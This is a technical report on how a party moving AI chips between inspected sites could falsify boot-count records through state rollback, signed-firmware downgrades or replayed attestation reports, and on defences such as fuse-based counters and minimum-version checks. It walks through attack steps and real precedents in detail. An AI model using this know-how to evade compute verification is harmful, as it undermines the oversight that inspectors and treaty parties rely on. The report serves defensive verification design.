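# Rollback and replay attacks on AI chip usage records, and the defences against them

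## The question put to the chip and the ways its answer can be falsified

An AI chip is a processor designed for training and running AI models. It can keep a usage record, such as a count of the times it has started up or the hours it has run. An inspector could later read that record to check whether anybody used the chip while it was out of sight. But the people who held the chip may have had good reason to falsify the record, and they can often do so without forging anything. In a rollback or replay attack, they bring back something old and genuine (an earlier copy of the chip's memory, an earlier release of its software, or an earlier signed report) and pass it off as current.

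The question is clearest when a chip travels from monitored site A to monitored site B, spending days or weeks on the road or in a warehouse. When it arrives, the verifier, for example an international inspectorate, has to establish whether it ran on the way. The host is the party that might cheat, since it holds the chip during the trip and controls its power, board, storage and network.

### Why an agreement would raise the question

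Proposals for checking what states do with AI tend to focus on chips because chips are physical. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that it is easier to place verifiable controls on computing hardware than on data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) support tracking chips as well as searching for secret data centres, because hidden sites may be hard to find and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several small sites. They propose locating the chips once and then keeping them under watch, but moving the chips interrupts that watch.

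The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how many such gaps there might be. States would have 120 days to ensure that every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) was in a declared facility open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into bigger halls. Every later transfer would need 14 days' notice and the approval of a technical body, which could demand chain-of-custody records, and inspectors could observe the transfer.

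If an inspector accompanies every crate, the chip's own record is nearly redundant. But inspectors would have to accompany many crates in 120 days, and the draft also allows emergency transfers that the technical body verifies only afterwards. The risk depends on the size of the shipment. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the limit above which their draft forbids a training run. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 H100s would need about twelve days. The host would have to wire them into a working cluster somewhere along the route, which would take substantial work, but it could plausibly explain the lost time as a delay of a few weeks at a depot.

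### A counter that should read 413

Ideally the chip would report how much computing it had done. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, Ansari (2026) rates on-chip metering of computation as "requires R&D", the grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. The H100 has performance counters for operations, memory accesses and power consumption, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that the user can reset such counters.

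A boot counter is much simpler. It goes up by one each time the chip starts, which happens rarely enough that the chip can save the new value every time, and it needs no power between starts. (O'Gara and colleagues also consider a battery inside a sealed enclosure, to keep more active monitoring running during shipping and storage.) A boot count doesn't show what the chip computed or for how long, but that information isn't needed to tell whether the chip ran at all.

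Suppose the counter reads 412 at the departure check at site A, and the verifier then sees the chip lose power. The arrival check at site B requires one boot, so a chip that stayed off on the way should read 413 during that check. If the host booted the chip six times on the way, it should read 419. The verifier needs to see the power go off at site A because a chip that never shuts down never adds to its count. A reading above 413 does not by itself prove cheating, because a carrier's test or a failed start would also raise the count. For the check to work, a chip that ran on the way must be unable to report 413.

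### The parts involved

Whether 413 can be trusted depends on where the chip stores the number and which software updates it. That software is firmware, which NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) defines as software that controls a device's hardware at a low level and is stored in the device's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. Two kinds of non-volatile memory matter here, and they differ in what the host can do to them.

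One kind of storage is external flash or EEPROM (electrically erasable programmable read-only memory), which typically sits in a small separate component on the same circuit board as the AI chip. It is cheap and holds a lot of data, but anyone with access to the board can usually read and rewrite it. The other is a set of fuses inside the AI chip. A fuse is a single bit that the chip can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Fuses are scarce, but because they can't be reset, they are a natural basis for a monotonic counter, which can only go up.

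When the chip powers on, the first part to start is the root of trust, a small component that holds the chip's secret keys and is used to verify everything else. In *Caliptra*, for example, the CHIPS Alliance's open design for data-centre processors including GPUs, the root of trust takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and settings, signs it with a key unique to that chip, and reports it to an outside party. In secure boot, the chip also checks that the firmware carries the manufacturer's valid signature and won't run it otherwise. This check blocks firmware that someone has tampered with, but it allows an old release that the manufacturer once signed, unless the chip also enforces a minimum version.

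At each boot, the firmware reads the stored boot count, adds one and saves the result. To learn the count, the verifier requests an attestation report, which describes the chip's identity and state. The chip signs the report with a key held inside it, and the verifier checks the signature against the matching public key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an arrangement in which the manufacturer keeps each device's public key on file. The verifier can also send a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, with the request. If the signed report contains that nonce, the chip must have signed it after the verifier chose the number.

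### What the host can do, and what it supposedly cannot

Between the two sites, the host has sole control of the chip and plenty of time to interfere. It resembles the adversary that Parno, Lorch and colleagues describe in *Memoir*, a system for protecting the stored state of sensitive software. That adversary can modify or delete anything in bulk storage, restore old versions of it, and cut the power at any moment. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a power cut timed to occur while a counter is being saved could leave the wrong value behind. The Caliptra threat model gives a physical attacker unrestricted access to the chip's connectors and ports. The host also controls the wires at both ends of the route, so it can delay, drop or swap any message between chip and verifier.

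By assumption, the host has neither the manufacturer's key for signing firmware nor the chip's own key for signing reports, and it cannot alter the silicon. Such assumptions are common. Parno and colleagues exclude sophisticated hardware attacks, and *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exclusion as standard for systems that rely on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor whose contents other software cannot read or change. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package but includes external disturbances of the voltage or clock.

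These exclusions are acceptable when the concern is a dishonest cloud provider, but less so when the host may be a government, the opponent Scher and Thiergart have in mind. They note that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location reports, and faking a boot count would be no harder. O'Gara and colleagues say that the makers of existing trusted execution environments did not design the physical protection for untrusted operators working without inspection.

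Petrie observes that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This helps against someone diverting a large shipment, but much less against someone tampering with a handful of chips. Ansari argues that absolute tamper-proofing is out of reach, so the sensible standard is hardware that shows signs of tampering, as in nuclear inspections. Neither point makes it safe to assume that the host cannot obtain the chip's signing key. If it does, it can write 413 into a report of its own, and no counter or nonce will reveal the forgery.

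The host could also break the chip, or wipe its storage so that it has no count to report. Parno and colleagues set such sabotage aside because an attacker can always switch a computer off. Under an inspection regime, sabotage would at least attract attention. The draft treaty treats broken chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction, so a dead chip at site B would still need an explanation.

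### Genuine but out of date

A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is still true. Security engineers call the first property authenticity and the second freshness. A bank statement from March is still genuine in June, but it is a poor guide to what is in the account. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general framework for attestation, counts a device's claims as fresh if they "still reflect the latest state" of the device.

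Stored data has the same weakness. The chip could encrypt its boot count and attach an authentication code that only the chip can compute. This would stop the host from writing a number of its choosing, but the host could still save the encrypted 412 with its code and put both back later. Chu and colleagues point out that an ordinary disk holds both the protected data and the data that proves its integrity, so an attacker can roll back both together. Parno and colleagues describe the restored copy as "internally consistent and cryptographically sound".

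A running machine can detect a rollback by comparing what it reads from storage with what it holds in working memory. Cutting the power erases working memory, so on restart, as Chu and colleagues explain, the software cannot tell a rollback from a harmless crash. Their example is a program that allows ten guesses at a password and keeps the count on disk. An attacker who keeps crashing the machine and restoring the disk can guess indefinitely. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025) make the general point in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that a trusted execution environment protects a program only while it executes, and once the power is off someone can revert its stored state undetectably. This limit applies to a chip in transit, which is supposed to be off for the whole trip.

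### Three ways to show 413

State rollback means replacing the current stored data with an earlier, genuine copy. The host copies the chip's external memory when the count is 412 and then boots the chip six times. Afterwards it restores the copy, so the boot at site B raises the count from 412 to 413.

A firmware downgrade makes a chip run an older firmware version that still carries a valid signature. The host loads a release from before the manufacturer added the boot counter and boots the chip six times, while the stored count stays at 412. It restores the current firmware before the chip reaches site B, and the arrival boot again produces 413. Petrie raises the same problem for chips that need a licence to run, because older signed firmware would have no licence check. An older release that does count boots could still help the host if it has a known flaw. The CHIPS Alliance's *Security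 Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* addresses this danger, where an attacker who controls the flash or the update path installs a vulnerable "signed-but-older version". Its remedy is to keep the minimum acceptable version in fuses.

Replay means presenting an old, genuine message as if the chip had just made it. After the first boot on the road, when the true count is 413, the host has the chip sign a report and saves it. At site B, the host presents this report instead of a new one, which would show 419.

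Writers do not always distinguish replay from rollback. Petrie uses "replay" for reloading past state into a chip's non-volatile memory, which this report calls state rollback. Parno and colleagues make a more useful distinction, in which a replay attacker resends an old message to a recipient, while a rollback attacker returns the recipient's own state to an earlier point.

A nonce stops the replay but not the state rollback. The report from the road cannot contain the nonce that the verifier picked at site B. After a state rollback, however, the chip signs a new report that has the right nonce but a count that is six boots out of date. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may have generated the values in a report long before it signs them, and they make the signer responsible for ensuring that the values are still fresh. A chip that has just started from restored memory cannot do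 that unless it also holds some value that the host cannot rewind.

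## Restoring an earlier copy of the chip's memory

The host can copy the chip's memory at a count of 412 and put the copy back after the hidden boots. It doesn't need to understand or decrypt the record to do this, as long as it copies every byte.

The host can only use a copy that matches the verifier's notes. The inspectorate wrote down a count of 412 at site A. If the host restored a copy from last year, when the count was 300, the chip would show 301 at site B and reveal the rollback. The host needs a copy that holds exactly 412, and it can make one at any time between the departure check and the first boot on the road, when nobody is watching.

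After a rollback, storage reflects only what Chu and colleagues call a "prefix of prior operations", meaning that the history is correct up to some point and everything later is missing.

### Why the old copy passes every test

Encryption, authentication codes, signatures and checksums (short numbers calculated from the data to reveal errors) do not stop the host, because it restores the old record together with any code, signature or checksum stored with it. Each check is a calculation on the stored data and, in some cases, a key. Those inputs are the same as when the count really was 412, so the calculation gives the same result.

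Tying the record to one chip does not prevent rollback either. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes Keyfort, a design for protected software on small connected devices, which derives its storage key from the device's identity and a fingerprint of the software. The host therefore can't substitute a record from another device, but it can still restore an older record from the same one.

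A date in the record would not help either. If the chip had been off for three weeks, its record would carry a date from its time at site A, and the restored copy carries the same date. A log in which every entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry would not solve the problem. It would reveal a change in the middle, but if the host cut off the last six entries, the remaining entries would still form a valid log.

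Restoring old data can be legitimate, as when an administrator restores a backup after a fault. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes a way to make such rollbacks auditable in cloud applications.

Chu and colleagues distinguish between detecting a rollback and recovering from one. Their system recovers by keeping copies of the data on other machines, which a chip in a crate cannot reach. But the verifier only needs detection. If the chip detected that its record was stale and did not report a count, the host would have to explain why. To detect this, the chip would need a value that the host cannot roll back, such as a count stored in fuses.

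Even then, Chu and colleagues point out that if a program acts before its new count is safely on disk, an attacker can cut the power in between and keep the count from rising, without rolling anything back. Firmware that counts boots should therefore save the higher number and confirm that it is saved before letting the chip do any work.

### The iPhone 5c experiment

The clearest public demonstration of state rollback involved a phone. In December 2015 the FBI recovered an iPhone 5c from a terrorist suspect, and it could not get past the passcode. Several outside experts suggested copying the phone's flash memory and restoring it after each batch of wrong guesses. FBI director James Comey said in March 2016 that this didn't work. Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, showed that it did. (NAND is the type of flash memory in the phone.)

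Skorobogatov did not break the phone's encryption, which was sound. The key to the user's data depended on the passcode and on a secret number that software could not read, built into the main processor, so an attacker couldn't copy the data to a faster computer and guess the passcode there. Every guess had to be made on the phone. After five wrong guesses the phone imposed a growing delay, up to an hour, and it could be set to erase everything after ten. But it kept its count of wrong guesses in the flash chip, a separate component on the circuit board.

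Skorobogatov removed that chip, wired it so he could move it between the phone and a test board, and made a backup. He then started the phone, entered six codes, switched it off, and restored the parts of the memory that had changed. When the phone started again, it allowed another six guesses. Each cycle took about 90 seconds. There are 10,000 four-digit codes, so finding the right one would take at most 1,667 cycles, or about 40 hours.

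Skorobogatov also made a working clone of the flash chip. With several clones ready, an attacker could restore one while using another, which would cut each cycle to 45 seconds and the whole search to about 20 hours. Six-digit codes would take about three months. The parts cost less than $100. Apple's undocumented commands for accessing the memory slowed him down, but he concluded that most of the phone's hardware countermeasures relied on obscurity.

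Removing the flash chip could damage the chip and the board. Flash also wears out with rewriting. Skorobogatov estimated that the original chip would survive a few thousand rewrites, which might be enough to find a four-digit code. Trying all six-digit codes without using clones of the chip would take more than 160,000 rewrites and very likely destroy the original.

Wear from restoring the memory protects a boot counter much less than it protects a passcode. Someone guessing a passcode has to restore the memory repeatedly, but a host hiding its use of an AI chip has to restore it only once per trip, however many times it booted the chip during that trip.

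### What later phones changed

Newer iPhones no longer rely on the main flash memory for this count. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a separate security processor inside the main chip, present since the iPhone 5s, with its own small non-volatile memory. In earlier models that memory is an EEPROM on a connection that only the Secure Enclave uses. Apple acknowledges that the EEPROM has no dedicated security features and is protected only by this physical connection.

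Starting with the A12 processor, Apple replaced the EEPROM with a Secure Storage Component. The component has its own cryptographic key and tamper detection, and it exchanges encrypted and authenticated messages with the Secure Enclave. Devices first released in autumn 2020 or later have a second version that includes "counter lockboxes". Each lockbox stores a count of passcode attempts, the maximum number allowed, and the values needed to check a passcode and recover the secret that unlocks the user's data.

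When someone enters a passcode, the component raises the count before checking the passcode. If the count exceeds the limit (ten on an iPhone), the component erases the lockbox, and the data becomes unreadable. Restoring an earlier copy of the main flash memory doesn't reset the count, because the count isn't stored there. Cutting the power after a wrong guess doesn't help the attacker either, because the count has already gone up.

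An AI chip could not use such a lockbox as a boot counter without changes. The count has eight bits, so it stops at 255 and cannot reach 412. It also returns to zero after a correct passcode, which a boot counter must never do. But the design shows that a separate component can resist rollback if it accepts commands only from the security processor it is paired with.

### The second log on used hard drives

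Hard drives record how many hours they have been switched on, which is much closer to the usage record an inspector would want. The count is one of the drive's SMART values (Self-Monitoring, Analysis and Reporting Technology), which any owner can read. In January 2025 a reader of heise, a German technology news site, bought two Seagate server drives as new. Heise's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods* reports that their SMART values looked normal, but a second Seagate log, FARM (Field Accessible Reliability Metrics), showed 10,000 hours on one and 15,000 on the other. The reader ordered replacements from another dealer, and those had run for 22,000 hours. Seagate confirmed that SMART values can be reset.

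By the time heise published *Fraud with Seagate hard disks*, about 50 readers had reported suspect drives. The drives typically showed a few hours of use in SMART but between 15,000 and 36,000 hours in FARM. Two smaller drives had FARM values of 50,000 hours, more than five and a half years of continuous running. The number of affected readers later rose to almost 200, and their drives averaged about 25,000 hours. heise's *Hard disk fraud* suggested that many of the drives came from Chinese computing farms for Chia, a cryptocurrency that uses storage space, and noted that the fraudsters could not "(yet?)" reset the FARM values.

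heise's *Even more sophisticated* soon reported drives on which somebody had changed the total hours in FARM as well, so comparing the two totals no longer exposed the fraud. The remaining evidence was the running time of the individual read/write heads, which FARM lists separately. Seagate explained that FARM draws its figures from several internal logs, which a person with the right knowledge can clear.

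The fraudsters reset particular values rather than rolling back a drive's state, and heise found no sign that they had restored an earlier copy of a drive's memory. A second log can expose a reset because changing one value creates a combination that never existed, such as a drive with a few hours in one log and 25,000 in another. It can't expose the restoration of a complete copy if both logs and the head hours are in the memory that the host copied, because they all return to the same earlier moment and agree with each other.

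Redundant logs would be less useful against a prepared host than the Seagate case suggests. A dealer who buys a drive after years of use has no copy of its memory from when it was new, but a host that knows an AI chip will be moved next month can copy its memory at the right time.

Redundancy still helps against someone who edits records one by one, since they have to find every copy and may miss one. The same fraud is harder for buyers to prove on Toshiba and Western Digital drives, which lack a comparable second log. Petrie recommends redundant meters on AI chips to catch a host that tampers with the wires carrying usage measurements, and rates them as medium importance. To protect against rollback, though, at least one record has to be stored where the host cannot rewrite it along with the rest.

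That place could be outside the device. heise advised buyers to check the production date and the manufacturer's warranty records, which a reseller can't change by editing the drive. An inspectorate has its departure reading, which rules out any earlier copy. It has no independent count of what happened afterwards, so that number has to come from the chip.

### From one chip to thousands

Skorobogatov worked on one phone at a time, but a host would need to alter many chips to gain much. To complete a forbidden training run within a few weeks, it would need hundreds of H100s and would have to falsify all their records. Petrie therefore prioritises attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. The cost of a rollback depends largely on where the record is stored.

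#### A separate component on the board

This is the easiest case for the host, which can rewrite ordinary flash or EEPROM without touching the AI chip's silicon. Skorobogatov needed 90 seconds per cycle, and at that rate a single workstation could restore 1,000 records in 25 hours. Most of that time was spent restarting the phone and rewriting large blocks of memory, so a small boot record might take less. Getting access to the memory on each board would be more work than restoring the records.

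But people already do this kind of work at scale. heise's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives* describes a storage room outside Kuala Lumpur where investigators found six men and almost 700 Seagate drives. The men were resetting the drives' usage values, cleaning and relabelling the drives, and shipping them to online customers. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. A government could surely organise something similar.

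The value of the chips would not deter the host much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses a price of $30,000 for an H100, which makes a shipment of 1,000 worth $30 million. If the work ruined one chip in a hundred, the host would lose ten chips, worth $300,000. It might worry more about having to account for the dead chips.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest making a system's components compare identifiers and reject unfamiliar parts. This could stop a host from fitting a cloned memory chip, but not from putting old data back into the original one. A storage component with its own key, like Apple's, would be a stronger defence. So would a sealed enclosure around the board, provided it still works without power, since many tamper sensors need electricity and the chip is supposed to be off. O'Gara and colleagues describe a kind of enclosure that avoids this problem because the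 chip derives a key from tiny physical variations in the enclosure. Breaking in changes these variations, so the chip can no longer recover the key.

#### Inside the chip package

An AI accelerator's package usually contains several pieces of silicon, including processors, memory, and a layer called an interposer that connects them. If the record is stored in one of these pieces and the wires to it stay inside the package, the host has to open the package to reach it. Each attempt puts a $30,000 chip at risk and is likely to leave marks. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker may still be able to separate the pieces and reassemble them. They also note that researchers have done little testing of tamper protections on high-performance AI chips, so any estimate of the attack's cost per chip is mostly guesswork.

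Visible marks would help the verifier most when the host has altered many chips. Suppose inspectors examine 50 chips, chosen at random from a shipment of 1,000, and can recognise an opened package. If the host opened 16 packages, the inspectors have about a 56% chance of finding at least one. If it opened 500, they are practically certain to.

#### On the die

If the record is on the same piece of silicon as the processor, the host has to alter or disturb the circuit itself. One tool for altering it is a focused ion beam, which removes or deposits material on a microscopic scale. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that advanced chips, such as those made with processes below 7 nanometres, have features too fine for the most common ion-beam tools. But much of his design's security comes from spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip, so that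 an attacker would have to defeat most of them. A single boot counter gives an attacker only one target, and O'Gara and colleagues report that ion-beam tools are getting cheaper.

The host could also try glitching, which means disturbing the chip, for example by changing its voltage, so that it skips a step. Petrie considers this usually unreliable against a single circuit. That would be a serious problem for a host with 1,000 chips to falsify. It might be a problem even with one chip, because each failed attempt to suppress the count would add another boot to a record the host can't reverse.

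However, moving the record onto the die requires new chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion and mentions building separate verification hardware as an alternative. On existing chips, the verifier is limited to whatever protected memory the manufacturer included.

#### No stored record at all

Petrie's 2025 design avoids the rollback problem by not saving the usage allowance. Each security circuit starts with an allowance of zero whenever the power comes on, so the host has no earlier allowance to restore. The chip can't do useful work until an outside authority sends a licence that matches a newly generated random number. If the authority keeps a list of the licences it issues, that list becomes the usage record, and the host never has access to it.

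This version would also need new chip hardware. Petrie's earlier paper describes a similar arrangement in firmware for chips without secure memory, in which the chip requests authorisation every time it starts. That could work on existing chips, as long as the host cannot load an older firmware version without this step.

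## Running older signed firmware, and minimum-version checks

If a host downgrades a chip to older signed firmware that has no boot counter, the stored count stays at its last value, such as 412, however often the chip runs. This works even if the count is stored in fuses, because the firmware still has to increment it.

### Why secure boot accepts old firmware

The chip's signature check ignores later releases, so a signature that was valid three years ago is still valid. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* says a separate version check is needed because obsolete software, including software with flaws that attackers know about, can still pass secure boot.

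The manufacturer could instead revoke the key it used to sign the old release. The CHIPS Alliance's documentation of Caliptra's start-up code describes fuses that permanently disable individual signing keys. But disabling a key blocks every release that depends on it, including good ones, and Caliptra allows at most four keys of its main type.

Nor would the host have trouble finding an old release. It can save a copy from its own chips before it updates them.

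Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, showed that attackers can still exploit a fixed firmware flaw if the processor accepts older releases. They studied AMD's first EPYC server processors, in which a small security processor signs reports that let cloud customers check how the provider has set up their virtual machines. Flaws in the security processor's firmware let the researchers extract the signing key. AMD fixed the flaws, but the processors still accepted the earlier releases. A dishonest provider could therefore install an old release, extract the key and reinstall the fixed release. Updating the firmware did not change the key, so the provider could keep forging reports. The researchers concluded that no software update could solve the problem.

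For a chip in transit, that means a downgrade could give the host the one thing it supposedly lacks, the chip's own signing key.

### A record that is current but false

The host usually doesn't need the key, because an older signed release is enough. It could use a release that predates the boot counter, one with a bug that makes the counter ignore certain kinds of restart, or one with an unrelated flaw that lets the host run its own code and turn the counting off.

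If the old firmware doesn't count usage, an attacker can run it without altering any data. The record that reaches site B is still the latest one the chip wrote, and its authentication code is correct. It also agrees with any second log or protected counter, because none of them advanced while the old firmware ran. Checks for state rollback therefore don't detect this attack.

The chip's permanent start-up code could do the counting, since the host can't replace that code with an older version, but the manufacturer can't fix flaws in it after the chip is made. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) exploited such a flaw in AMD's third-generation EPYC processors. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 but could not remove it from existing chips.

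### The minimum-version rule

The usual defence is to give each release a security version number and have the chip store the lowest one it will accept. Manufacturers raise this number when they fix a security flaw, not with every release, so several releases can share one. The manufacturer signs the number along with the firmware, so the host can't relabel an old release as a new one.

At start-up, the chip compares the release's version with the stored minimum and rejects the release if its version is lower. Otherwise, the chip loads it. If the version is higher than the minimum, the chip may also raise the minimum, which permanently blocks the versions in between.

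Scher and Thiergart call this protection critical for any firmware-based rules that change over time. New rules would reach the chips as new firmware, so a host that could reinstall the old firmware could escape them.

An attacker who can lower the stored minimum version can bring back vulnerable firmware, and one who can raise it can block future updates, according to MITRE's *CWE-1328*, an entry in a public catalogue of design weaknesses. MITRE recommends storing the number in fuses and strictly controlling who can write to them. In Caliptra-based chips, according to the CHIPS Alliance, only permanent start-up code burns these fuses, and only when a properly signed release requires it.

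### Jetson: a minimum for the table of minimums

NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes a complete version of this check for the Jetson Orin series. These are small computers for robots and similar devices, not data-centre accelerators, but they show the practical difficulties well.

A Jetson starts up in stages, with many separate pieces of software, and its processor doesn't have enough fuses to store a minimum version for each piece. NVIDIA therefore lists the minimums for the later pieces in a signed configuration table. The table has its own version number, and the minimum for that number is stored in fuses. An early boot stage checks the table's version number against the fuses, so later stages can rely on the minimums in the table.

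The table's minimum has four groups of 32 fuses. Each increase burns one fuse, so the minimum can go up 4 × 32 = 128 times. At one increase a month, the fuses would last more than ten years.

NVIDIA demonstrates the check with UEFI, the firmware that starts the operating system. The developer sets UEFI's version to 3 and installs everything, so the table lists 3 as UEFI's minimum. The developer then installs a UEFI image labelled version 1 without changing the table. At the next start, the boot software detects that version 1 is below the minimum and stops.

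Raising UEFI's minimum takes more work than burning a fuse. The device can't edit the table by itself, because any edit would invalidate the table's signature. The developer has to enter the higher minimum, raise the table's own version number, and install the new table along with the new UEFI.

The scheme therefore depends on the device having a current table. An earlier table also has a valid signature but lists lower minimums. The fuses are supposed to block it, but the boot software raises the minimum version for the table itself only after somebody burns a separate opt-in fuse. If that fuse hasn't been burned, a host should be able to install an old table together with an equally old UEFI, and the two would match.

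A Jetson can also hold two copies of the table, labelled A and B. Whether the minimum in the fuses goes up then depends on the lower of the two versions, so a host could keep the minimum from rising by leaving an old table in one slot. An inspector who sees new firmware running therefore can't conclude that the minimum has risen, and needs a reading of the minimum itself.

### Android: a minimum that can return to zero

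Android Verified Boot, which checks an Android phone's operating system at start-up, uses version numbers called rollback indexes. A phone can have several, for different parts of its software, and it rejects an image if any of the image's indexes is lower than the corresponding stored one.

Android phones often have two software slots as well, so that a failed update doesn't leave the phone unusable. The phone raises its stored indexes only after it marks the new slot as successful, and in one suggested design it waits until the next restart to do so. On an AI chip with the same design, an inspector who installed new firmware at site A and read the minimum straight away would still see the old value.

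The bigger difference from Jetson is where the number is stored. Android requires storage that reveals tampering by the operating system, but it doesn't require fuses. U-Boot's *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, the documentation for a widely used boot loader, describes a configuration that keeps the indexes in a protected area of flash memory. A number stored there can be lowered, and Android's rules allow this. The phone sets all its stored indexes to zero when the owner unlocks it to install other software, and again when the owner locks it. While the phone is unlocked, it doesn't have to check versions.

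Android safeguards this by requiring someone to be physically present to unlock the phone, erasing the user's data, and displaying a warning at every start. These measures protect an owner against a thief or a remote attacker, but they would do little against a host that has the chip in its own warehouse. The host could copy the usage record beforehand and restore it after the erasure. Once it locked the chip again and started the current firmware, the minimum version would return to its old value.

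### Which reading covers the trip

The minimum firmware version a chip will accept can be lower than the version it is running. The CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a chip that runs version 10 while its minimum is 7. Its owner can still go back to versions 7, 8 and 9.

Owners have good reasons to want that slack. They may be introducing version 10 gradually and want to be able to return to an older version if it causes trouble. Raising the minimum is permanent, and if a manufacturer raises it by mistake, the only remedy is another release at or above the new minimum. In the CHIPS Alliance's design, the firmware for a chip's other components can therefore request a minimum below its own version. For Caliptra's own firmware, the minimum rises automatically to match each newer version.

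Suppose the boot counter has worked properly only since version 8. A chip leaves site A running version 10, with a boot count of 412 and a minimum allowed version of 7. During the trip, the host installs version 7 and boots the chip six times, none of which are counted. It then reinstalls version 10. At site B, the chip starts up, adds one to its count, and signs a report that gives its version as 10 and its count as 413. The report is genuine and new, and the chip is running version 10, but the version number in the report doesn't show which version ran during the trip.

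The minimum does have a bearing on it, because it can only go up. If the minimum was 8 when the chip left site A, it was at least 8 at every later moment, so the chip can't have loaded anything older than version 8 on the way. In symbols, if *m*(*t*) is the minimum at time *t*, *v*(*t*) is the version running, and the chip departs at time *t*₀, then for every later time

*v*(*t*) ≥ *m*(*t*) ≥ *m*(*t*₀).

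The verifier has to read the minimum version at departure. A reading of 10 at site B wouldn't help, because the host could have run version 7 for three weeks with the minimum at 7, then raised it to 10 the day before delivery.

The verifier also needs a signed report to include the minimum version, because it can't inspect the fuses directly. In Caliptra, according to the CHIPS Alliance, the fingerprint taken at start-up covers the running version and the minimum from the fuses, among other values. A verifier that knows the expected values can recalculate the fingerprint and check whether it matches. This minimum is for Caliptra's own firmware, so if another component kept the boot count, the verifier would need that component's minimum too. A manufacturer can leave a component without its own minimum, so that only the minimum for the whole firmware package applies.

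The same fingerprint covers a fuse that turns off the version check, which the CHIPS Alliance intends only for development and manufacturing. If the host found a way to burn this fuse in transit, the minimum version read at departure would no longer guarantee that the chip rejects older firmware. But the host couldn't restore the fuse, so the arrival report would show that it had been burned. The verifier should therefore check the minimum version at departure and this fuse at arrival.

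Caliptra also has a "journey" register that accumulates the fingerprints of successive firmware updates. It could reveal a downgrade on a machine that stays on. However, the chip clears the register each time it starts from power-off, so the register holds no record of firmware that ran before the last power-on.

### Letting old firmware run, but without the new keys

Shen and Qin explain that AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, known as Milan, let the host load an old release of the security processor's main firmware but deny old releases the keys that belong to newer ones.

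Each processor has a root secret in its fuses. The start-up code puts this secret through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and repeats the step more times for older firmware. In simplified form, the secret for version *k* is

*s*ₖ = *H*²⁵⁵⁻ᵏ(*s*₂₅₅),

where *s*₂₅₅ is the root secret and *H* is the one-way function. Version 10 receives the result of 245 steps. It can apply the function once more to get version 9's secret, but it can't work backwards to version 11's. The processor signs its reports with a key derived from this secret, so firmware at version 9 can't produce a report that passes for version 10. Caliptra has a similar ladder of keys, in addition to its minimum-version check.

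This solves the problem Buhren and colleagues found, where a key extracted under old firmware remained valid after the update. It doesn't solve the problem of uncounted boots. Older firmware that doesn't update the usage record doesn't need the newer keys, and version 10 can be running again before anyone asks for a report, which it then signs with the proper key.

The approach also depends on keeping the root secret safe. Shen and Qin started a Milan processor with an early signed release, used the 2021 flaw to run their own code, and recovered the root secret entirely in software. With that secret they could forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

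They told AMD about this second stage in April 2026. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack relied on a flaw it had already disclosed. That isn't very reassuring, since the version-dependent keys were supposed to contain that flaw. A minimum-version check in the start-up code would probably have stopped the attack at its first step by blocking the early release. AMD's later generations have an extra check on decrypted firmware, which blocks this entry route.

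### One flawed release is enough

Even a perfect minimum-version check accepts every signed release at or above the minimum. If the minimum is 8, every release with security version 8 or higher has to count boots correctly, because the host can exploit any one that doesn't. A flawed release can be recent, as NVIDIA found in 2021.

In February 2021, NVIDIA announced that its new RTX 3060 graphics card would mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at only about half speed (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Miners were buying up graphics cards, and NVIDIA wanted to leave more for gamers. The card's driver, the software a computer uses to control it, would detect the mining calculation and slow it down. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* describes the limiter as combining changes to the hardware, the card's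 firmware and the driver.

The card went on sale on 25 February. Less than three weeks later, NVIDIA itself released a driver without the complete limiter (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The driver, version 470.05, was a test version for developers and members of Microsoft's Windows Insider programme. Notebookcheck reported that the card mined at 25 million calculations per second with the limiter and at 45 to 50 million with the new driver. NVIDIA confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations.

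NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but Notebookcheck found that it was still freely available for download. Smith pointed out that the card accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it, and that miners should be able to keep using it indefinitely. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners prefer Linux, and because some of its other checks for mining still worked.

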